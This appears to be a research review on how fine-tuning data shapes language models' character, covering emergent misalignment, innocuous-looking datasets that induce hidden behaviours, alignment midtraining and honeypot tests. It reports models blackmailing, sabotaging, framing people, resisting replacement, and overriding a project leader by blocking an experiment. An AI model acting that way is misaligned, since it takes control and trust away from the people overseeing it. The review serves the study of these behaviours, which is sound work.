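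Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reran this set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, and also got misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code. With rank-1 adaptation, 10.4% of all the model's answers were misaligned, a larger share than at the higher ranks they tried.

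Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the character inside the network. They subtracted a model's average hidden state over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones, and called the difference a "persona direction". Adding this direction to a second model, which shared only its pre-training with the first, made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. The effect is modest, but the direction would be unlikely to work in the second model unless both had inherited something similar from pre-training. Removing a model's own persona direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, which suggests that one direction captures only part of the character.

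None of this explains why training would produce a general change when a narrow one would fit the data. A model could learn to give bad financial advice and behave well otherwise. Soligo and colleagues compared the two outcomes, and *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training data. Training minimizes loss, so ordinary training would tend to find the general solution first. The general solution may fit better because a narrowly misaligned model must also learn when not to give bad advice, and examples that contain only bad advice don't reward it for that.

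*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether a different training schedule could avoid this. It tried 29 schedules for one model and one domain, and found none that improved the model's broad behaviour while keeping the training loss as low. This leaves open whether different data would help, though the educational control suggests it would.

### Old bird names and ordinary-looking data

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model's behavior broadly. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century. For example, it might say that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. Betley's team called this weird generalization. A change of character can explain the result, because people who used those names mostly lived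 in the 19th century, but damage to the model's safety training can't, because the names are harmless.

Until recently, only a few dozen such cases were known, and they may have been rare exceptions. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for more in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona, resistance to being shut down, and distress. They then used several methods, including a form of artificial evolution, to find sets of about 150 examples that looked like normal training data but produced one of these behaviours. They found 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

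The team searched for the datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them also worked on all five other models tested, which had up to 14 billion. For the 19th-century persona, 85% did. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read samples of the data correctly named a behaviour it would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These numbers show that many surprising datasets exist, but not how often a developer would come across one by accident, because Ye and colleagues went looking for them. The behaviours often appeared at modest rates, and some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when the team trained on them again. Ye and colleagues do cite an accidental case, Anthropic's report that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after release.

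### Stories about other people

In all of these experiments, the fine-tuned model gives the odd answers in the Assistant's own voice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters, each written in reply to a user who asks for a story. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful character, who then starts slipping harmful advice into otherwise friendly answers. In the rest, everyone stays polite and the advice stays good.

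The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine, cooking and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the benign stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. So 100 examples, 1.7% of a small dataset, were enough to make an assistant sometimes act vindictively, although it had only written about such behavior in fiction. Tests with only polite users would not have revealed this.

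A character's tastes also carried over to the model. In another set of stories, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at dislike, for example through fingers that pause over the keyboard. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration and 66% after stories in which the character seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which did not appear in the stories.

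The model's resemblance to a character affected whether it copied that character. In the training stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters start talking about crows. The animals were also swapped, in case one was easier to learn. The trained assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. It also copied characters with links to elite universities more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones (49.6% against 21.7%).

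This supports the view that a small update can have broad effects, but it is hard to explain with the persona selection model. A story about a vindictive human is not direct evidence of the Assistant's character, since an honest author can write a villain. Pre-training is also unlikely to have produced a character who talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* proposes instead that the model learns to link an internal state to a behaviour. If its state while writing about a helpful person resembles its state while being a helpful assistant, the behaviour carries over. On this account, fine-tuning can add new habits to an existing character as well as select among characters.

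### Bad character and bad advice

If fine-tuning works by changing a model's character, data that expresses a character should have more effect than data that merely contains errors. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. For comparison, they used an existing dataset of incorrect advice that expressed no particular character.

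Su and colleagues use "latent variable" to mean a quantity that is never stated in the data but influences many answers at once. Models trained on the evil answers became clearly misaligned across varied prompts, while those trained on incorrect advice scored close to zero for misalignment. The evil models also kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them. So training on the evil answers changed the models' tendencies without reducing their knowledge.

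The comparison somewhat favours the character data. Su's team counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and the evil training data was much closer to that definition than the incorrect advice was. Training on bad advice can cause broader misalignment by other measures. Drake and Eberstadt found that about 22% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on harmful medical advice. Su's result is therefore better evidence that character can change without a loss of ability than that training on mistakes is harmless.

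### How quickly evidence could add up

The strictest version of the persona selection model treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. The model begins with some probability for each character, and every training example raises the probability of the characters who would have produced it. Suppose that each example is L times as likely to come from character B as from character A. L is called the likelihood ratio, and after n independent examples,

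odds of B to A = starting odds × Lⁿ

As an illustration with invented numbers, let the starting odds be one to a million against B. The number of examples needed to reach even odds is ln(1,000,000) / ln(L):

| Likelihood ratio L | Information per example | Examples to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.014 bits | about 1,390 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 bits | about 145 |
| 2 | 1 bit | about 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 6 |

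The total in every row is about 20 bits, which is about a tenth of the 208 bits that the thirteen-parameter update to a mathematics model could hold. Picking out a character the model has already learned takes very little information, though describing a new one from scratch might take a lot.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on L, which depends on context. If a user asks for insecure code for a class, a good assistant and a bad one might both write it, so L is close to 1. If L is exactly 1, Lⁿ is also 1, and no amount of such data would shift the odds. This matches the result of the educational control.

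### Where gradient training departs from this picture

Taken literally, the formula predicts far too large a change. With L = 1.1 and Betley's 6,000 examples, the odds in favour of the bad character would have more than 240 digits, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the formula assumes the examples are independent, when the thousandth insecure program adds little to what the first few hundred implied. Insecure code also fits several characters, since a careless or sarcastic programmer might write it without wanting to harm humanity.

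Fine-tuning also differs more fundamentally from Bayesian reasoning because it works by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. Someone reasoning by Bayes' rule learns nothing from reading the same evidence twice, but a model often changes further with every pass through the data. The choice of which weights to train also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The evidence about the Assistant's character was identical, so Bayes' rule alone can't account for the difference. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training the adapter drew on the existing bad character as a shortcut because the adapter had less room for a specialised solution.

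Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, explain broad effects without mentioning characters at all. Each training example has a gradient, which records how its output would respond to a small change in each weight. Fine-tuning on a few examples moves the weights roughly along a combination of these gradients. If outputs on some other subject also respond to movement in those directions, they will change as well. Under certain assumptions, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound:

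spillover ≥ c γ² × (average squared change on the training examples)

Here spillover is the average squared change in the outputs on the other subject, and c is a constant that depends on how smooth and well-behaved the model is. The overlap γ measures the minimum strength with which outputs on the other subject respond to movement in the directions used for training.

So keeping the update small does not by itself prevent spillover, because a short move in a direction that many outputs share can change all of them. In the paper's experiments, overlap predicted spillover, while similarity between the training inputs and the test inputs did not. But those experiments used linear and other simple models, and the proof assumes a squared-error loss that language models don't normally use. The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows, and it guarantees only that other outputs change,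 a condition that random damage would meet. The idea of a character is still needed to explain why training a model on old bird names leads it to say other things a Victorian might say.

Marks and colleagues themselves think the Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the task was a harmless probability problem or a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time, whereas its base model was close to even. Because the coin toss was in the user's message, this result shows that post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. A model that had only learned which character the Assistant is would have had no reason to favour either outcome.

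### Easily selected, easily deselected

If fine-tuning on 20 examples can bring out a character in a model, fine-tuning on 20 opposite examples might reverse the change. Selecting a character could then be as shallow as learning a format, except that the format also includes a set of values.

The Bayesian illustration supports this objection only in part. With L = 2, the odds in favour of the new character are about 1,000 to one after 30 examples and about a million to one after 40. The model would behave almost identically in both cases, but returning to even odds would take about 10 contrary examples in the first case and 20 in the second. The longer training continues after the behaviour has changed, therefore, the harder it is to deselect the new character.

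Rao and colleagues conclude that misalignment and recovery are both brittle and depend on surface features of the data. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 examples and stayed low even when they returned to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The study covers one model and mostly one dataset, but it weakens the evidence for both a deep change of character and a quick recovery.

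A prompt can also switch characters without further training. When *Story Imprinting* used a system prompt to make its assistant dismissive, the assistant stopped favouring the helpful character's habit and took up the dismissive character's. Fine-tuning had taught the model both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared.

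## The view that the kind of training matters more than the amount

In the Bayesian picture of fine-tuning, the number of examples needed to change a model's character depends on the likelihood ratio, which reflects what the examples contain, and on the starting odds, which reflect what the model learned in earlier stages. If both vary widely, no single number of examples can mark the point where a disposition changes, because a hundred examples of one kind may outweigh ten thousand of another. This is the central claim of the third view, which could be right even if the persona selection model is wrong. Much of the support for this view comes from experiments in which researchers held the amount of training roughly fixed and changed its content or timing.

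### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic faced this question while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing engineers in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues used honeypots, tests that give a model a goal and an unethical shortcut to it. In three honeypots, the shortcuts were blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three.

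To lower the rate, the team fine-tuned the model on dilemmas similar to the tests. They used about 10,000 generated transcripts, or 30 million tokens, selected because the assistant didn't take the shortcut. The rate fell only to 15%. The team then collected new answers with an added system prompt, which told the model to think carefully about its role and to work openly within society's rules, and removed that prompt before training. The new answers made the same choice but reasoned more about the ethics of it. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because the team got similar results when they repeated some of the runs with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

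Next, Kutasov and colleagues moved the dilemma from the assistant to the user. In their "difficult advice" data, a user asks for help when breaking a norm or getting around oversight would serve a reasonable goal. In one example, a power grid's cybersecurity architect wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now outpace the staff. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the human decision. Claude has nothing at stake in these conversations and takes no action.

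| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Right choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Right choices with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Right choices with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on 3 million tokens of advice had the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data, about 28 times as much. Both datasets contain ethical reasoning, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of reasons over demonstrations alone. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the conversations' subject, because Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended character and values. Without this rewrite, misbehaviour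 was 19%, barely better than with no training. The prompts about users' dilemmas therefore had little effect by themselves, and the advice data's advantage may come more from careful answers than from the switch from acting to advising.

Training on advice also worked better on tests unlike the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored better overall than models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data. Released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypot-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is more informative.

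Adding variety to the training tasks helped even when the additions seemed irrelevant. Kutasov's team took RL tasks that consisted of harmful chat requests and added tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts, without changing the requests. The model's scores on the honeypots improved faster than with the plain tasks, although the tools were useless for the requests.

### Documents that shape what the examples teach

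Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude was falling back on pre-training text about AIs, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that suspicion. The team therefore trained a base model further on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

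The amount still mattered here. Blackmail kept falling as the team enlarged the set of documents, up to 350 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the advice data.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such gains last by running RL on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. The better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout. The RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, though, so the result doesn't show that the lead would survive training for other purposes.

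Li, Wichers and colleagues studied this use of documents more systematically in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The developers first write a model spec, which describes how the model should behave and why. A language model then generates a large, varied set of documents that discuss the spec. The model being trained learns to predict the text of these documents, as in pre-training, and is then fine-tuned on examples of the desired behaviour.

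In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues gave two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B different specs. Both specs called for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a commitment to affordable things and the other to a fondness for American ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy with the affordability spec favoured cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

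The two sets of fine-tuning examples were identical, so they can't explain the difference. They fit both values equally well, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, so they left the odds between the values where the documents had set them. Neither the documents nor the cheese chats produced the full effect alone, since models trained on the documents but not the chats generalized less well.

A more serious test put models in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that the company might replace it, and it could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent that. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on one-turn chats cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on chats that included written reasoning, left misbehaviour at 48% and 14%, respectively.

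After training on 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same result, depending on the model and on whether the chats included reasoning. But that saving doesn't count the documents, which are also training data. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to as many as 80,000 chats with reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misbehaviour without any documents. On that test, at least, enough fine-tuning made up for the lack of document training.

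Li and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in a spec matter or only its level of detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules: one with the bare rules, one with explanations added, and one with enough subrules added to match the length of the explained version. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm, which Qwen2.5-32B did 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B the rates were 6%, 2% and zero, which are too close together to conclude much from.

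### How little it takes to override the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method in a fictional shipping business. Their models choose which crew to send on a trading run, either by maximizing profit or by following a charter of seven clauses. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents that favoured one of the two motives. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives pick the same crew. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time, much as one would expect from the cheese experiment.

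Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

The Bayesian formula makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they don't change the odds between them. If the choice rates reflect those odds, a fall from 90% to 13% changes them by a factor of about 60. Spread over 164 examples, that change requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1.025 per example, because 1.025¹⁶⁴ ≈ 57. Both runs used 8,192 examples, so counting examples alone would not reveal the reversal.

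In conversation, the overridden charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. The documents had a more lasting effect on what the model said than on its choices.

The documents also only partly made up for clauses missing from fine-tuning. In one run, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five clauses of the charter, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, which is a problem for teaching principles for situations that nobody can demonstrate. The effect was also weaker with RL than with SFT. In a Gemma 4 model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after SFT but by only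 8% after RL without written reasoning.

Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better recipes than the public ones they followed.

### Reading about AI during pre-training

If documents can set the starting odds, the ordinary web text about AI in a model's training data should do so too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then gave all four the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

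The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one, such as an action that would help the AI preserve itself or gain power. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time before post-training, and the model with added good examples did so 9% of the time. After post-training, with the same system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%. On questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents hadn't covered, the good examples cut the rate before post-training from 40% to 6%.

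The model trained on more text about badly behaved AIs started out worse than the ordinary model, at 51%, but was better aligned after the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to steer away from bad behaviour once it has a clear concept of that behaviour. The reversal doesn't fit a simple account in which each document makes the model slightly more like the character it depicts.

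Adding good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as many throughout. Misalignment after post-training was 15.2% with the late examples and 13.2% with the larger set.

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and these models were too weak for agent tasks. They also were not trained with RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) addressed both gaps by training a model similar to o4-mini on the same synthetic documents. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

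On questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues found. On most chat tests, the two copies trained on documents about AI scored about the same, and neither did worse than the third. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests were indistinguishable. On one benchmark about concern for people's welfare, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did best. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped simply by making alignment more prominent.

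Kutasov's team did find that training on its documents improved behaviour in agent tests, and the improvement persisted through RL. But the documents described Claude's own character and the reasons behind it, and the RL rewarded harmlessness. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these factors explains the different results.

### Why most preference data leaves values alone

Early training that doesn't use documents can also shape the effect of a later stage. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked, at many points during post-training, how Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 550 contested questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The paper defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance across its answers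 to the questions on that topic.

SFT changed these values early in training. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made it more supportive of immigration instead. Each model learned the slant of its data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

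The next stage, preference optimization on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, mostly preserved the values that SFT had set. However, one method, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

The form of the DPO loss helps to explain why common preference data does so little. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β [ log p(a | x)/p₀(a | x) − log p(b | x)/p₀(b | x) ] )

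where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the probability of a up and that of b down, so whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels. If both support immigration and a is clearer and more polite, the model learns clarity and politeness. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the two datasets were like this, with differences in length, tone or wording and almost none in values.

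They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was marked as preferred, DPO increased Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO, an RL method that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, had no effect, though a weaker penalty allowed more change. The number of pairs stayed the same, so the algorithm mattered as well as the content. These results measure stated opinions, which may not predict what a model does when it has tools.

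The conduct of Google DeepMind's models may follow a similar pattern. The company's researchers compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only the SFT stage with the released versions. The two sets scored similarly on tests that included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on coding tasks. The researchers don't extend this conclusion to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

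There is evidence that RL can shape a disposition. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that RL on realistic scenarios designed to reward beneficial traits improved scores on dozens of tests, and that the gains extended beyond the subjects used in training. If a training stage leaves a model's values unchanged, that may be because the stage contains little about values.

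A small part of a dataset can be decisive, as another experiment at Google DeepMind shows. Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers written either by Gemini 3.1 Pro or by models from other companies. After training on Gemini's answers, the model's output often expressed doubt that the year was really 2026, and the model was more prone to blackmail in a contrived test. The doubts about the date depended on the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. They appeared when only those prompts had Gemini's answers and disappeared when only those prompts had the other models' answers.

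Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, presumably because the rest of Gemini's answers showed the same tendency more weakly. Increasing blackmail took even less data. Gemini's answers to just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, in which one of the models had refused a request, were enough.

### Separating quality from quantity

In many comparisons, the kind of data that works better is also the larger dataset. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. Training on synthetic documents raised its score on a 26-question test to 77%, while training on question-and-answer examples raised it to 40%. But the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the examples, so the format may not explain the difference. The documents' advantage also disappeared after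 fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Kutasov's comparison of equal-sized datasets avoids this problem, but datasets with the same number of tokens can contain different amounts of information. An answer that includes the reasons for a choice may contain more information about the assistant's character than one that only states the choice. The apparent effect of the kind of training could therefore be partly an effect of the amount, if researchers measure amount in bits instead of tokens.

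The quality of a dataset also depends on its examples taken together. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Every example looked sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" Adding more examples of the same kind would presumably have made this worse.

That project was also one of the few attempts by another company to use Anthropic's methods. Fine-tuning on advice-style chats improved Gemini's results on all four safety tests, and midtraining helped on most of them. Each test differed in some way from the training data. The researchers worked on midtraining for weeks before getting a positive result, and their early models could list the intended traits but did not yet reliably act on them.

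Most of the evidence about agents still comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Kutasov and colleagues studied their own company's models using its tests and constitution. They warn that details they haven't documented may matter elsewhere. There are also few tests. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new situations in which models fail.

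In one of the researchers' scenarios, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader decides to go ahead anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13, though both told the team each time. The researchers were searching for failures and refined this scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so the counts don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But they show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test may still override the people it works for when it disagrees with them.

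## Whether a small update means a superficial change

Researchers sometimes infer from the small size of an update that it changed the model only superficially. The evidence supports this fairly well for ability. Training thirteen numbers can improve a model's mathematics, probably because the model already had most of the ability. But the evidence doesn't show that such a small update must leave the model's character mostly unchanged.

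### How many numbers have to be right

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) begins with a toy problem. The task is to choose 1,000 numbers, in ten groups of 100, so that the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Because these sums impose only ten conditions, there are 990 independent directions in which the numbers can change from any solution without breaking a condition. The intrinsic dimension is the number of remaining directions, 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalizes this into a definition based on the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

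Nobody can count the conditions directly in a neural network. Li and colleagues therefore estimate their number by training in a random slice of the space of possible weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

Here θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, and θ_d is a much shorter list of d numbers that begin at zero. P is a fixed random projection that converts θ_d into a change to the full set of weights. Training adjusts only θ_d. If d is below the intrinsic dimension, the weights that training can reach will almost certainly include no solution, so the experimenters raise d until training succeeds.

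Li and colleagues define d90 as the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the score it gets when training can adjust all its weights. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. They chose 90% because the d needed to match the full score could be almost as large as D, and it changed a lot with tiny random differences in accuracy.

A small network for reading handwritten digits had 199,210 weights and a d90 of about 750. Across versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of up to 24, d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so d90 seemed to depend more on the problem's difficulty than on the network's size.

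The measure suits fine-tuning because θ₀ can be the weights of a pre-trained model. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two early families of language models used mostly to classify text. In two of its tasks, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC uses pairs of sentences and has about 3,700 training examples, while QQP uses pairs of questions and has about 363,000. The table gives d90 for each.

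| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so 207 is a tiny number. Those 207 numbers include a scaling factor for each layer, which lets training change some layers more than others. Without the scaling factors, the model needed 322 numbers. Both figures are upper limits, since a better projection than a random one might need fewer. QQP has about 100 times as much data as MRPC, but its d90 for RoBERTa-Large is less than four times as large.

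Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily as pre-training continued, although pre-training never used the data for those tasks. It also tended to be lower in larger models, across many model families. The researchers interpret d90 as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pre-trained model. RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers take up 828 bytes at 32 bits each.

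The 90% target is less demanding than it sounds because it is measured from zero, not from the model's starting score. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores 50%. If the fully tuned model scores 85%, the target is 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of the way from guessing to 85%. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures how much of the gap between the untuned model and the fully tuned one is closed. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap, but closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands.

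### Thirteen parameters

In February 2026, Morris and colleagues extended this approach to models that write out solutions to problems. Ordinary LoRA can't go below millions of trainable numbers in a large model, so they devised TinyLoRA, which can go down to one. It changes each weight matrix W as follows:

W' = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

The matrices U, S and V come from W and describe the few directions (two, in the main experiments) in which W amplifies its input most. Each Pᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix that mixes those directions. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each mixture to add. Different layers can share the same v's, so a few numbers can adjust the whole network.

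Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference in terms of signal and noise. SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of a written solution, including the writer's wording and layout, and a very small update soon runs out of capacity to store them. In RL, the model attempts each problem several times, and the only useful signal is whether each answer was right. If the model opens with "Let's see" as often in wrong answers as in right ones, the rewards don't make that phrase more or less likely overall. But if it checks a sum more often in right answers, the rewards for checking add up over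 many attempts.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the model learned from its own text in RL and from solutions from another source in SFT. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A later table in the same paper lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from another team's work, and at 91.8% after 13-parameter training on harder problems. The final score is nearly the same as in the earlier result, but the gain is 3.6 points instead of 15. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the prompt or from how the grader recognised answers. With the later table's figures, the 90% rule would give an intrinsic dimension of zero, because the starting score is already more than 90% of the fully tuned score of 91.7%.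 Harder tests left more room for improvement. The average score over six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, retested TinyLoRA on ten models. With up to four trainable numbers, RL raised the scores of the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 6.9 points with four numbers, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with an ordinary LoRA adapter of 81 million. Morris and colleagues had also found Qwen easier to change than Llama, and they suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Small updates work well when pre-training has prepared the model for the task, but can do very little otherwise.

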